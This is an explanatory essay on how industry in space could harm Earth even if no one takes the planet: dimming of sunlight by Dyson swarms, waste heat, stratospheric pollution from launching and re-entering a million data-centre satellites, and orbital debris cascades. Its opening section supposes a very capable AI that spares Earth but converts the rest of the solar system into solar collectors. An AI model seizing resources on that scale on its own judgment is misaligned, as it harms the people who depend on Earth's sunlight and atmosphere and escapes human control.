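# How AI Industry in Space Could Harm an Earth It Leaves Alone

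## What sparing Earth means, and how the planet could still be harmed

A spared Earth is one that no AI system occupies, mines or claims while industry expands elsewhere in the solar system. The idea belongs to scenarios in which very capable AI systems, or the firms and states that run them, move computing and manufacturing into space and agree to leave Earth alone. Such an agreement would not guarantee that people could go on living there. Industry in space can dim the Sun, give off heat, pollute the upper atmosphere and fill the orbits around Earth with debris without anyone owning land on the planet.

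The forum post *What percent of the sun would a Dyson Sphere cover?* asks how badly off Earth would be, and how soon, if a moderately kind AI left it alone but turned the rest of the solar system into solar collectors. The post grants that such an AI could probably redirect sunlight to Earth using few of its resources, which other writers dispute, but still asks about the physical limits. Those limits are easier to state than an AI's motives, and they depend on a legal rule about taking places and on the balance between the energy Earth absorbs and gives off.

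### A rule about taking

Non-appropriation is a rule that nobody may take a place as their own. The best-known example is Article II of the 1967 *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, usually called the Outer Space Treaty. The article bars states from appropriating outer space, the Moon or any other celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or in any other way. A promise to spare Earth would extend the same protection to Earth, and it would have to bind AI systems and their operators as well as states.

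Such a rule governs only possession. A landowner who never enters the neighbour's garden can still build a wall that shades it, and a ban on trespass doesn't prevent that. Other articles of the treaty do deal with harm, but a promise not to take Earth copies only Article II.

### Earth's energy balance

Much of the effect that distant industry could have on the climate depends on how much power Earth absorbs. At Earth's distance from the Sun, a surface directly facing the Sun receives 1,361 watts of sunlight per square metre. Earth intercepts this light over a disc of area πr², but the globe's surface area is four times as large, 4πr², so the average over day and night and all latitudes is 340 watts per square metre. Clouds, air, ice and ground reflect about 30% of that back to space, a share called the albedo. The remaining 238 watts per square metre warm the planet.

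Earth can lose this energy only by radiating it away, almost all of it as infrared light, and the power that a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. A planet that absorbs more than it emits therefore warms until the two are equal. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (2026) gives the balance in its simplest form:

(1 − α) × S / 4 = σ × T⁴

Here S is the incoming sunlight, α the albedo, σ the Stefan–Boltzmann constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power) and T the effective temperature, the temperature at which the planet radiates as much as it absorbs. With the numbers for Earth:

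- absorbed power = 0.70 × 1,361 / 4 = 238 W/m²
- T⁴ = 238 / (5.67 × 10⁻⁸) = 4.20 × 10⁹
- T = 255 K, or about −18 °C

Satellite measurements are very close to this. *State of CERES* (Loeb 2026), a status report on NASA's radiation-measuring instruments, gives averages for the ten years to February 2026: 340.2 watts per square metre arriving, 242.1 absorbed and 240.9 emitted. Earth therefore reflects just under 29% of the incoming sunlight, and its emission again corresponds to 255 K. Earth is accumulating the difference between absorption and emission, about 1.25 watts per square metre, mostly in the oceans.

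The ground averages about 288 K, or 15 °C, which is much warmer than 255 K, because greenhouse gases and clouds absorb much of the infrared light it emits and send some of it back down. The surface emits 398 watts per square metre, but only 239 leave the top of the atmosphere, according to *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, 2021), a chapter of the latest full assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

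The formula also makes it easy to see where outside industry can interfere. Anything that stands between Earth and the Sun lowers S, and so would moving Earth outwards, since sunlight weakens with the square of the distance. Particles in the upper atmosphere can change α. Infrared light from machinery elsewhere in the solar system adds a new term on the left-hand side, an extra H watts per square metre that Earth must also radiate away:

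(1 − α) × S / 4 + H = σ × T⁴

### From watts to degrees

Because of the fourth power, a small percentage change in absorbed power produces about a quarter of that percentage change in effective temperature. One percent more power is 2.4 watts per square metre, and it raises the effective temperature by a quarter of one percent of 255 K, or about 0.6 K. Larger changes follow from the same formula:

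| Change in absorbed power | Effective temperature | Difference from today |
|---|---|---|
| −50% | 214.1 K | −40.5 K |
| −10% | 248.0 K | −6.6 K |
| −1% | 253.9 K | −0.6 K |
| none | 254.6 K | 0 |
| +1% | 255.2 K | +0.6 K |
| +10% | 260.7 K | +6.1 K |

These figures assume that nothing else about the planet changes. But warmer air holds more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas, and melting snow and sea ice uncover darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. Cloud cover changes too. Together these responses, which climate scientists call feedbacks, amplify the original change.

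Forster and colleagues express the amplification as the extra power that Earth sends to space for each degree of surface warming. This is 3.22 watts per square metre without feedbacks and 1.16 with them (very likely range 0.51 to 1.81), so with feedbacks the surface has to warm nearly three times as far to restore the balance. Dividing 2.4 watts by each number gives the surface warming from one percent more absorbed power, which is about 0.7 °C without feedbacks and about 2 °C with them (range 1.3 to 4.7 °C). The first figure is slightly more than the 0.6 K above because the surface is warmer than the effective temperature. When the change comes from sunlight, quick adjustments in the stratosphere and in clouds reduce the effect by roughly a tenth, which leaves the central estimate near 2 °C. One percent less sunlight would cool the surface by a similar amount.

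One percent is large compared with recent changes in Earth's energy balance. In the same assessment, all human influence on that balance between 1750 and 2019 came to 2.72 watts per square metre, just over one percent of what Earth absorbs. The calculated warming by 2019 was 1.29 °C, less than the eventual effect because the oceans take up heat and delay the response. The Sun's output varies by about 1 watt in 1,361, or 0.07%, over its eleven-year cycle.

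The figure of 2 °C may be too low. Loeb reports on a workshop in March 2026 where about 45 researchers discussed why Earth's energy surplus has grown faster than climate models reproduce. One possible explanation is that the climate is two or even three times as sensitive as the models project, in which case a 1% loss would mean something like 4 to 6 °C. The participants also had other candidate explanations, including that scientists have underestimated the effect of changing aerosols, and the question remains open. Multiplying 2 °C by ten also wouldn't reliably give the effect of a 10% loss, because feedbacks change as the planet warms or cools. The larger entries in the table are probably best read as lower bounds on what would happen at the surface.

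### Swarms, covering fraction and waste heat

The largest industry that anyone has proposed for the solar system is a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors that orbit a star and together capture much of its light. The idea dates from 1960, when the physicist Freeman Dyson's *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* suggested that astronomers look for alien industry by its heat. Dyson calculated that population and industry growing at 1% a year would expand by a factor of a trillion in about 3,000 years. Such growth could eventually draw on a star's whole output, which for the Sun is about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. Jupiter has enough material to cover a sphere at twice Earth's distance from the Sun with a layer two to three metres thick, and taking the planet apart would use as much energy as the Sun emits in 800 years. Dyson presented this as something that might have happened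 around other stars, not as a forecast for the solar system.

In his paper, Dyson meant a loose collection of objects on independent orbits, but many readers imagined a solid shell. He corrected them the same year, calling a shell "mechanically impossible", as Wright (2020) recounts. Wright calculates that, to resist buckling under the Sun's gravity, a shell ten metres thick would need a material about a billion times stiffer than the stiffest one known.

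The size of a swarm is its covering fraction, the share of the sky around the Sun that its collectors block, from 0 for no swarm to 1 for a complete one. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, writes it as the total area of the collectors divided by the area of the sphere on which they orbit:

F = N × A / (4πR²)

where N is the number of collectors, A the area of each and R their distance from the Sun. (The formula holds as long as few collectors overlap.) At one astronomical unit (AU), the mean distance from Earth to the Sun, the sphere has an area of 2.8 × 10¹⁷ square kilometres. A covering fraction of just 0.01 would take collectors with the combined area of 5.5 million Earths. Closer in, the same fraction needs far less material, since the area shrinks with the square of the distance.

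Wright points out that over long periods a swarm can do no significant work without shedding the energy it absorbs, either as waste heat or in a more orderly form such as a laser beam or radio transmission. Waste heat is the energy that any machine, including a computer, must eventually give off, mostly as infrared light. From outside, Dyson's full-sized example would look like a dark object at 200 to 300 K that shines in infrared as strongly as the star inside it.

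The arrangement of the collectors matters more to Earth than the covering fraction. Collectors inside Earth's orbit would, on average, block a share of Earth's sunlight equal to the covering fraction if they were spread evenly in all directions, and none if their operators kept them out of the region between the Sun's disc and Earth. A swarm that covers half the sky around the Sun could therefore block half of Earth's sunlight or none of it. Some of the lost power would reach Earth as infrared, depending on where the operators point their radiators, but plants cannot grow on infrared. Collectors beyond Earth's orbit block no sunlight on its way to the planet, though their waste heat can still reach it.

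### From filings to swarms

The question is no longer only speculative. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to a million orbital data centres, satellites that run AI computation on solar power. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes SpaceX calling them the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". Such a civilisation, named after the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, commands the entire output of its star. The FCC conditionally approved the request on 25 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan* (2026).

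It would be a very small step. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, by the research organisation Forethought, cites a McKinsey projection that the world's data centres will need 171 to 219 gigawatts by 2030. The Sun emits about two million billion times as much. But Forethought finds it credible that space could house much of the new AI computing capacity of the 2030s, if launch costs fall far enough. Besides SpaceX, Google has announced a project, Blue Origin has applied for 51,600 satellites and the startup Starcloud for 88,000, and a Chinese constellation has already run an AI model in orbit.

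The number of rivals matters because their effects on Earth's energy balance add up. Suppose ten operators each reduce the power Earth absorbs by a tenth of one percent. Each could truthfully say that its own reduction was not much larger than the Sun's natural variation over its cycle and would cool Earth by about 0.2 °C. Together they would cool the planet by about 2 °C, even though each would have kept a promise not to take Earth.

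Industry could reach a spared Earth in six main ways, given here roughly in order of scale:

1. Launches and re-entries for a million data-centre satellites put exhaust and metal particles into the upper atmosphere.
2. Satellites crowd Earth orbit until collisions produce fragments that cause further collisions.
3. A swarm built from the planet Mercury takes sunlight that was on its way to Earth.
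4. A shell of solar panels beyond Earth's orbit leaves the sunlight alone but sends waste heat inwards.
5. The operators of a Dyson swarm stop steering it, and its collectors begin to smash one another to pieces.
6. Miners take apart Mercury, the Moon and asteroids, and move very large masses around the solar system.

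## Launches and re-entries for one million data-centre satellites

A data centre in orbit draws no power or water from Earth, but the rockets that launch its satellites leave exhaust all the way up through the atmosphere. At the end of its life, each satellite re-enters the atmosphere, where most of it turns to vapour and dust. With the million-satellite licence of November 2026, a government approved launches and re-entries on an industrial scale for the first time.

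### The licence and its timetable

In its application of 30 January 2026, SpaceX proposed flying the satellites at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 km and asked the FCC to exempt it from the usual deadlines for putting satellites into service. The FCC approved the fleet, which SpaceX calls Starmind, in order DA 26-1273 but still set four deadlines, according to International Business Times UK. The authorisation lapses if SpaceX misses them. The licence runs for 15 years from the day SpaceX certifies that its first satellite is working.

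| Deadline | Satellites in service | Average growth needed since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 | |
| 25 November 2035 | 100,000 | 137 a day |
| 25 November 2038 | 500,000 | 365 a day |
| 25 November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 684 a day |

The last column assumes that SpaceX meets each deadline on the final day and that no satellite wears out along the way. The company could start earlier and build up more evenly.

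Published accounts differ on how high the satellites will fly. The application's upper limit was 2,000 km, but New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (2026) and TechRadar's *This will be a great asset to America and the world* (2026) both give the range in the FCC's order as 500 to 1,002 km. The upper figure matches a sample layout in SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), its 16 March reply to critics of the plan. That layout puts 998,240 satellites between 686 and 1,002 km. Half would follow orbits tilted 30 degrees to the equator, and half would follow sun-synchronous orbits, which pass near the poles and keep a steady angle to the Sun, so that the satellites' panels are almost always in light. All of them would fly above 600 km, where SpaceX may not deploy until it has filed a final plan for dealing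 with debris.

Each satellite would span 70 to 75 metres with its panels open and generate up to 250 kilowatts, New Atlas reports. A million would generate up to 250 gigawatts, somewhat more than McKinsey projects for all the world's data centres in 2030.

### Five hundred and fifty a day

Operators expect to replace data-centre satellites about every five years, as chips improve and parts fail. Keeping a million in service would therefore mean launching 200,000 a year, or about 550 a day, and disposing of as many. Brown arrives at roughly the same number in *Space Rush* (2026). Launches could peak earlier, though. If SpaceX kept exactly to the timetable, between 2038 and 2040 it would have to add 684 satellites a day and also replace those it launched between 2033 and 2035, for a total of about 820 a day.

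The total mass depends on the weight of each satellite, which SpaceX has not settled in public. *SpaceX wants to put 1 million AI satellites in orbit* (Pultarova, 2026) cites estimates of up to 7.5 tonnes, compared with 0.8 tonnes for the most common Starlink satellite today. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, has spoken of 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne (quoted in van Berkel, 2026, *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*). At that ratio, a 250-kilowatt satellite would weigh only 2.5 tonnes. The next table shows the effect of different satellite weights if Starship, the very large reusable rocket SpaceX is developing, can lift 200 tonnes per flight.

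| Weight of one satellite | Mass launched, and later re-entering, each year | Starship flights each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 tonnes | 500,000 tonnes | 2,500 |
| 5 tonnes | 1,000,000 tonnes | 5,000 |
| 7.5 tonnes | 1,500,000 tonnes | 7,500 |

The world made about 330 orbital launches in 2025. Pultarova also mentions an Ars Technica estimate of up to 15,300 Starship flights a year. That is about 13 satellites per flight, as one would expect if the satellites are heavy and Starship lifts only 100 tonnes.

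### How the exhaust and the dust do harm

Pollution at high altitude lasts much longer than pollution near the ground. Rain and wind clear most of what cars and chimneys emit within weeks, the atmospheric chemist Eloise Marais of University College London (UCL) told Pultarova. The stratosphere, the layer between about 10 and 50 km up, has no rain. It is also warmer at the top than at the bottom, so its air doesn't overturn as the air below does, and fine particles leave only through a slow circulation that sinks towards the poles. Soot from rockets can stay up for about three years. If it does, a constant launch rate would eventually leave three years' worth of soot in the stratosphere.

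Soot, or black carbon, forms when an engine does not burn all the carbon in its fuel. In the stratosphere, the dark particles absorb sunlight, which warms the air around them and slightly dims the surface below. This is why some accounts describe rocket soot as warming and others as cooling. The planet as a whole takes in a little more energy, because the soot absorbs light that clouds and ice would have reflected, but much of the extra heat stays in the stratosphere and radiates to space from there.

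Ozone is at risk from other substances. It is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule, and it shields the surface from most of the Sun's ultraviolet light. A single chlorine atom can destroy it in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can repeat the cycle, so a small amount of chlorine destroys a lot of ozone. The chlorine in rocket exhaust comes from solid fuel, which many boosters burn. Starship burns methane with liquid oxygen and emits no chlorine.

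Nitric oxide (NO) can replace chlorine in both reactions, and every re-entry produces some, whatever the spacecraft is made of. An object that hits the upper atmosphere at seven or eight kilometres a second heats the air in front of it enough for nitrogen and oxygen to combine. A reusable rocket stage also produces nitric oxide this way each time it re-enters.

Alumina, or aluminium oxide, forms when the aluminium in a satellite's body burns. Its particles can help chlorine destroy ozone, though they don't attack ozone themselves. Most of the chlorine in the stratosphere is held in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which don't destroy ozone. On the surface of a solid particle, these two compounds can react with each other and release chlorine gas, which sunlight splits into single atoms that attack ozone. Much of that chlorine comes from the refrigerants and spray-can gases that governments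 agreed to phase out under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and it will take decades to clear. Even a fleet launched entirely on methane could therefore increase ozone loss when its satellites burn up.

### Effects at today's traffic

About 10% of the aerosol particles (solid or liquid particles small enough to float in air) in the stratosphere already contain elements from old satellites and rocket bodies, according to studies cited in *Global 3D rocket launch and re-entry air pollutant and CO2 emissions* (2024). This shows that the material reaches the ozone layer and stays there for a while, but not that it has caused any harm yet.

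Pollution figures come from inventories, in which researchers list every launch and re-entry and estimate the emissions from each. Boley and Byers (2021), in *Satellite mega-constellations create risks in Low Earth Orbit*, warned that re-entering Starlink satellites alone could one day put more aluminium into the upper atmosphere than meteoroids do. Barker, Marais and McDowell (2024), in *Developing inventories of by-products from satellite megaconstellation launches and disposal*, estimated that re-entries of all artificial objects released about 960 tonnes of alumina in 2022, seven times the natural supply. Those re-entries also produced about 4,200 tonnes of nitrogen oxides, a third of what meteors produce.

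Researchers estimate the effects of launch and re-entry emissions by feeding an inventory of them into a computer model of the atmosphere's chemistry and winds. *Impact of Rocket Launch and Space Debris Air Pollutant Emissions* (Ryan, Marais and colleagues, 2022) did this for the launches and re-entries of 2019. The modelled loss of stratospheric ozone was 0.01% worldwide, far too little to detect among natural variations. Chlorine from solid fuel and nitrogen oxides from re-entry each caused about half of it.

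*Soot from rocket launches is polluting Earth's upper atmosphere* (Dumé, 2026) describes a follow-up study by the UCL group, published in *Earth's Future* in 2026. The researchers, led by Connor Barker, used launch and re-entry data from 2020 to 2022, when large satellite fleets first took off, to project emissions to 2029. By then the space industry would release about 870 tonnes of soot a year, more than all the passenger cars in the United Kingdom. They found that soot in the upper atmosphere is 540 times as effective at altering the climate as soot from sources on the ground. It slightly cools the surface, but this effect is very small compared with the warming from greenhouse gases. Barker expects the projection to be too low because launches have since grown faster than they did from 2020 to 2022.

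In an early version of the modelling, described in *Defining the environmental impacts of satellite megaconstellation missions*, Barker, Marais and Eastham (2025) calculated a radiative forcing of −3.38 milliwatts per square metre for all space missions in summer 2029, a loss of roughly one part in 70,000 of the power that Earth absorbs. Radiative forcing is the change in Earth's energy balance before the surface temperature has responded. Ozone depletion contributed more to this forcing than soot did. These values were preliminary, and the team was still testing how much they depended on poorly known properties of the particles.

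### Scaling up to a million satellites

The most widely quoted estimate for Starmind itself is that launch emissions would rise to 70 to 150 times their present level. Tangermann (2026), in *Putting One Million SpaceX Data Centers in Space Would Be an Environmental Catastrophe*, reports that it comes from a paper by Marais and Barker due to appear in *Earth and Space Chemistry*. News accounts differ on what would increase and by how much. Tangermann writes that launch emissions would grow more than 150-fold from 2025, and nitrogen oxides from re-entry up to 150-fold. A 2026 Daily Sabah explainer applies the range of 70 to 150 to launches and re-entries together. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Ученые предупреждают, что выбросы от запусков и возвращения космических аппаратов* (2026), applies it to launches alone and adds that the mass of re-entering objects would grow 200- to 280-fold.

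Marais and Barker assumed a future version of Starship that lifts 200 tonnes, which gives at least 5,000 flights a year, or about 14 a day. This is 15 times the number of launches in 2025, so a 150-fold increase in emissions implies that each Starship flight emits ten times as much as an average launch today. They extrapolated nitrogen oxide emissions from NASA's Space Shuttle because nobody has published how much Starship and its booster produce as they come back. On that basis, the fleet would emit as much nitrogen oxide a year as a European country. They did not estimate metal pollution because SpaceX hasn't disclosed what the satellites will be made of.

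Geekweek's *5 tysięcy startów rocznie. Plan SpaceX może doprowadzić do katastrofy atmosferycznej* (2026), a Polish report on the same work, adds two figures. Starship could leak about 60,000 tonnes of methane a year during fuelling and landing, and about 200,000 tonnes of satellite material would vaporise. The second figure looks low. Five thousand full Starships would lift a million tonnes a year, and once the fleet was complete, nearly as much would have to come down. For the figure to be right, either a large part of each satellite survives re-entry, which is not what SpaceX intends, or the satellites weigh only about a tonne and need far fewer flights.

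Aluminium gains 89% in weight when it combines with oxygen to form alumina. If a million tonnes of satellites re-enter each year, half of that mass is aluminium and all the aluminium burns, they would produce about 940,000 tonnes (0.94 teragrams) of alumina a year. That is roughly a thousand times the 2022 amount and nearly 7,000 times the natural supply. The figure might fall to a fifth of this if the satellites weigh less or contain less aluminium, but it would still be far more than researchers have observed.

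No published simulation has modelled anything close to this much re-entering mass. Van Berkel summarises a simulation by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) that assumed 10,000 tonnes a year. The alumina collected at latitudes above 30 degrees in both hemispheres, at heights of 10 to 30 km, which includes much of the ozone layer. It changed heating rates in the mesosphere, the layer above the stratosphere, enough to shift temperatures there by 1.5 K. It also weakened the springtime ozone hole, which was a favourable effect for the polar regions. Starmind would bring down 50 to 150 times as much mass as NOAA assumed. Scaling up NOAA's results by the same factor would be guesswork, because winds and chemistry may respond quite differently to a load that size.

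Rough bounds are easier to give for the climate than for the atmosphere's chemistry. Marais told Pultarova that a Starship flight could produce about as much soot as a flight of Falcon 9, SpaceX's current rocket. Starship's methane burns more cleanly than Falcon 9's kerosene, but Starship burns far more fuel. If so, soot would grow about 15-fold, in line with the number of launches, rather than 150-fold. Scaling the preliminary forcing for 2029 by 15 gives −0.05 watts per square metre, and by 150 gives −0.5. With the central climate response of Forster and colleagues, these values correspond to a surface cooling of about 0.04 to 0.4 °C. The upper end would be noticeable, comparable to losing 0.2% of the power that Earth absorbs, but well short of a threat to habitability.

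Re-entry caused half of the 0.01% ozone loss in 2019, and 150 times that half is 0.75%. The true multiple is probably larger, because re-entries became more frequent between 2019 and 2025, so a loss of one or two percent seems possible from nitrogen oxides alone. Refrigerants and similar gases had thinned the ozone layer by about 5% worldwide at their worst, in the early 1990s. Alumina would add to the loss from nitrogen oxides, by an amount nobody can yet estimate. The alumina is perhaps the most worrying effect of the launches and re-entries, because the quantity is so far outside experience and the reactions on the particles' surfaces are among the least understood.

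### SpaceX's replies

In its March filing, SpaceX accepts that questions about launches and re-entries are reasonable, given the gaps in what scientists know, and offers four answers.

Reusable rockets have a smaller manufacturing footprint per launch, since the operator doesn't have to build a new rocket each time or throw away the upper stage, but their benefit to the upper atmosphere is less clear. *Space Sustainability* (2026), a review of the environmental effects of spaceflight, points out that a reusable rocket must carry extra propellant for its return. It therefore burns more on the way up, and its re-entry burn adds a spike of emissions in the highest layers of the atmosphere. A smaller footprint per launch would also matter little if the number of launches grew fifteenfold.

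SpaceX also argues that orbital data centres are cleaner than the power plants they would replace. Andrew Wilson, who studies the sustainability of spaceflight at Glasgow Caledonian University, told Pultarova that one Starship launch causes emissions equivalent to about 76,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Five thousand launches a year would cause 380 million tonnes. Gas-fired plants emit about 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, so using them to supply 250 gigawatts around the clock would emit nearly 900 million tonnes a year. On these numbers, the launches would emit less than the gas plants. But that advantage disappears at 15,300 launches a year, and there is none over solar, wind or nuclear power on the ground. Carbon dioxide is also not the main concern with pollution released directly into the stratosphere.

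SpaceX also says that it will work with the US National Science Foundation, NASA and others to improve models of how satellites burn up, and that it will time some re-entries so that scientists can observe them. This would help a good deal, because too few measurements exist.

SpaceX's remaining promise is to deploy in phases, starting with a much smaller fleet, monitoring its actual effects and adjusting before scaling up. But those effects would emerge long after launch. A satellite that goes up in 2035 burns up in about 2040, and its dust may then take years to show its full effect on ozone. If SpaceX launches only as fast as its licence requires, the first hundred thousand satellites will re-enter between 2038 and 2040, while the company is doubling the fleet from half a million to a million. An earlier start would leave more time to learn. Aaron Boley, who studies space sustainability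 at the University of British Columbia, told Pultarova that scientists need to understand the effects before a million satellites go up. The FCC has ruled that launch emissions are outside its remit, which leaves SpaceX and other agencies to act on whatever the monitoring finds.

SpaceX told regulators that its satellites would burn up completely so that no pieces hit people on the ground, according to Daily Sabah. But the more completely a satellite burns, the more of its metal stays in the atmosphere. Bringing satellites down in one piece would avoid most of the alumina, but it would require heat shields and somewhere safe to land 550 large objects a day.

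### Doubts that the fleet will fly

All of this assumes that SpaceX builds what it has permission to build, and there are good reasons to doubt that it will. Amazon, a rival with an interest in the outcome, called the plan a "lofty ambition rather than a real plan", according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). But SpaceX also told investors before its stock market listing that orbital data centres rely on unproven technology and may not be commercially viable, Daily Sabah reports. Operators also tend to ask for more satellites than they expect to launch. SpaceX once sought approval for 42,000 Starlink satellites and had just over 11,000 in orbit in November 2026.

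The rocket, Starship, isn't ready either. It was still flying tests in 2026. In one of them, the booster exploded, and SpaceX caught the returning ship at its launch pad a day later. Moving from test flights to 14 flights a day would be a larger step than any the launch industry has taken.

Van Berkel compares a one-gigawatt data centre on the ground with 8,000 satellites of 100 kilowatts each, linked by lasers. Training a large AI model requires all the chips to exchange data constantly, and the laser links carry too little of it. Van Berkel concludes that orbit could work for inference (running a finished model for its users), but that training the largest models there is unlikely to be competitive. Inference may well be a large enough market, but Musk's target of adding 100 gigawatts a year is well above the investment that van Berkel's sources project for AI training and inference worldwide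 in 2030.

A much smaller fleet would reduce the problem but not remove it. If SpaceX reached only its 2035 milestone of 100,000 satellites, at five tonnes each, and then only replaced those that wore out, it would still need 500 Starship flights a year, which is more launches than the whole world made in 2025. About 55 satellites would burn up every day. Their combined mass would be 100,000 tonnes a year, ten times the mass in NOAA's simulation. The fleets that Blue Origin and Starcloud have applied for would add to this.

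## Collisions and crowding in Earth orbit

Operators can bring a satellite down on schedule only while they still control it. A satellite that fails at high altitude may stay in orbit for centuries, at risk of hitting others. If enough objects share the same orbits, fragments from each collision cause more collisions, and debris accumulates even without new launches. Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais of NASA described this cascade, now usually called the Kessler syndrome, in their 1978 paper *Collision Frequency of Artificial Satellites*.

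### How one crash leads to more

Objects in low Earth orbit travel at 7 to 8 km a second, and their paths cross at all angles. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (Marcy, 2026) puts the relative speed between a satellite on a near-polar orbit and debris circling above the equator at about 10 km a second. At that speed a one-kilogram fragment carries 50 million joules, as much energy as 12 kg of TNT. By a common rule of thumb, an impact shatters a satellite if it delivers more than 40 joules per gram of the satellite's mass, so this fragment could break up a satellite of up to 1.25 tonnes. A heavier satellite would lose whatever part the fragment struck and would often stop working.

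NASA's standard breakup model estimates how many pieces a shattering crash produces:

number of fragments longer than L = 0.1 × M^0.75 × L^−1.71

where M is the combined mass in kilograms and L a length in metres. In 2009 a dead Russian satellite hit a working American one, Iridium 33, about 790 km up. Together they weighed roughly 1.5 tonnes, for which the formula gives 1,200 pieces larger than 10 cm. Trackers eventually catalogued about 2,300, so the model may be on the low side. For two data-centre satellites of five tonnes each, it gives about 5,000 pieces larger than 10 cm and 260,000 larger than 1 cm.

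If nobody steers the objects, the frequency of crashes follows from simple geometry:

crashes per second = ½ × N² × A × v / V

Here N is the number of objects, A the target area two of them present to each other, v their typical relative speed and V the volume of space they share. Each object sweeps through a volume of A × v every second and, on average, hits N × A × v / V others in that time. Multiplying by N gives the total for all the objects, and the factor of one half avoids counting each crash twice. Doubling the number of objects therefore quadruples the crash rate.

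Air drag is the only thing that clears debris without human help. At 400 km, enough air remains to slow an object, which then sinks into denser air and burns up within months. The same process takes a few years at 550 km, a century or more at 800 km, and centuries at 1,000 km, where the air is roughly a thousand times thinner than at 400 km. Drag removes debris in proportion to the number of objects, while crashes add debris in proportion to the square of that number. Each altitude therefore has a critical number of objects above which crashes add debris faster than drag removes it.

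### Debris today and the CRASH Clock

The number of satellites grew from about 2,000 in May 2019 to more than 14,000 in February 2026, according to *Large or bright satellite constellations* (Hainaut, 2026). With dead satellites and tracked debris, the total is over 32,000. Most debris is too small to track. The European Space Agency estimated that more than 231 million pieces between 1 mm and 10 cm were in orbit on 1 February 2026 (Daily Sabah, *SpaceX's Starmind*). Pieces between 1 and 10 cm are probably the most troublesome, because they can disable a satellite but are usually missed by the radars that would warn its operator. Marcy, citing the agency's 2025 report, reports more than a million of these in low Earth orbit. Experts expect debris to keep increasing even if all launches stopped today, so some altitudes may already be past the critical number.

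Working satellites avoid most crashes by moving out of the way. In a 2026 study in *Acta Astronautica*, Thiele, Heiland, Boley and Lawler use their CRASH Clock to estimate how soon two objects would come close enough to collide if all satellites stopped manoeuvring. They calculate this time from the catalogue of tracked objects, using the crowding at each altitude and the objects' sizes and speeds. In 2018, before SpaceX began launching Starlink in bulk, the estimate was more than a hundred days. Boley, Lawler and Rein (2026) report in *Rings in the Sky* that it is now below three days.

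After a severe solar storm or a fleet-wide software fault, operators would have roughly three days to regain control before a first possible crash, though a cascade would take far longer to develop. If a million satellites joined today's 14,000 and mixed with them at random, the number of objects would rise 72-fold and the crash rate about 5,200-fold, which would cut three days to less than a minute. This estimate leaves out that Starmind's rings would keep their spacing for a while after control failed, which would lengthen the time, and that the new satellites would be much larger targets, which would shorten it. Boley and colleagues expect that such a fleet would leave operators essentially no usable time to react.

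### Two thousand dead satellites a year

Boley and colleagues estimate that about 1% of Starlink satellites fail in orbit. SpaceX told the FCC in March 2026 that it had only one inactive satellite in orbit after more than 20,000 satellite-years of operation. Both figures can be right because Starlink satellites fly low enough for drag to remove a dead one within a few years.

Atmospheric drag would not clear Starmind's dead satellites as quickly. If 1% of the 200,000 replacements it needs each year failed, they would leave 2,000 dead satellites annually. Hugh Lewis, who studies space debris at the University of Birmingham, also speaks of thousands a year. At 2,000 a year, fifteen years at full size would leave 30,000, about twice the number of satellites in orbit today. A failure rate of 0.1% would still leave 3,000 over the same period. Dead satellites whose panels stay open would sink several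 times faster than compact ones, but from 1,000 km the descent could still take a century or more.

Satellites that still function would constantly have to avoid collisions. Carpineti reports in *FCC Approves Musk's Plan For 1 Million Satellites* that Lewis predicts one avoidance manoeuvre somewhere in the fleet every 0.03 seconds. That comes to one manoeuvre per satellite about every eight hours. In SpaceX's sample layout, each sun-synchronous ring holds more than 11,000 satellites spaced four kilometres apart, so each follows about half a second behind the one ahead. Boley and colleagues also calculate that about 7% of the fleet, or 70,000 satellites, would be climbing to their orbits or coming down at any time, if each journey takes two months, as it roughly does for Starlink.

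Relative to debris crossing at 10 km a second, a million of SpaceX's planned satellites would sweep through about 126 billion cubic kilometres a year. The whole region where SpaceX plans to put them, between altitudes of 686 and 1,002 km, has a volume of 207 billion cubic kilometres. The estimate assumes that each satellite has an area of about 800 square metres, including panels and radiators, and presents half of it on average, as a flat object turned at random would. SpaceX argues that its satellites would occupy only 0.005% of the 1.1 trillion cubic kilometres between 500 and 2,000 km, leaving room for several competing systems of similar size. That percentage is correct for the volume of a tube one kilometre wide around each of the 1,544 orbital paths, but it doesn't account for the satellites' motion or for debris that crosses the tubes.

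A stray fragment in that band would hit a satellite about once every 20 months if none dodged. Pieces between 1 and 10 cm are mostly too small to dodge. If a tenth of the roughly one million pieces this size in low Earth orbit are in the band, they would hit the fleet about 60,000 times a year, by a rough estimate. Most of the hits would only punch holes in thin panels. But if dense parts such as computers and batteries make up a twentieth of the satellites' area, those parts would take about 3,000 hits a year. Debris could then disable as many satellites as ordinary faults do.

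### The FCC's condition above 600 km

The FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan for satellites below 600 km. Before launching any higher, SpaceX must apply to modify its licence and file a final plan, according to International Business Times UK. SpaceX's sample layout lies entirely above 600 km, so the company has a licence for a million satellites but cannot yet launch the fleet it has described. The FCC made a similar distinction in January 2026, when it doubled SpaceX's approved second-generation Starlink fleet to 15,000 satellites but put off a decision on 14,988 others meant for orbits above 600 km, SatNews (2026) reports.

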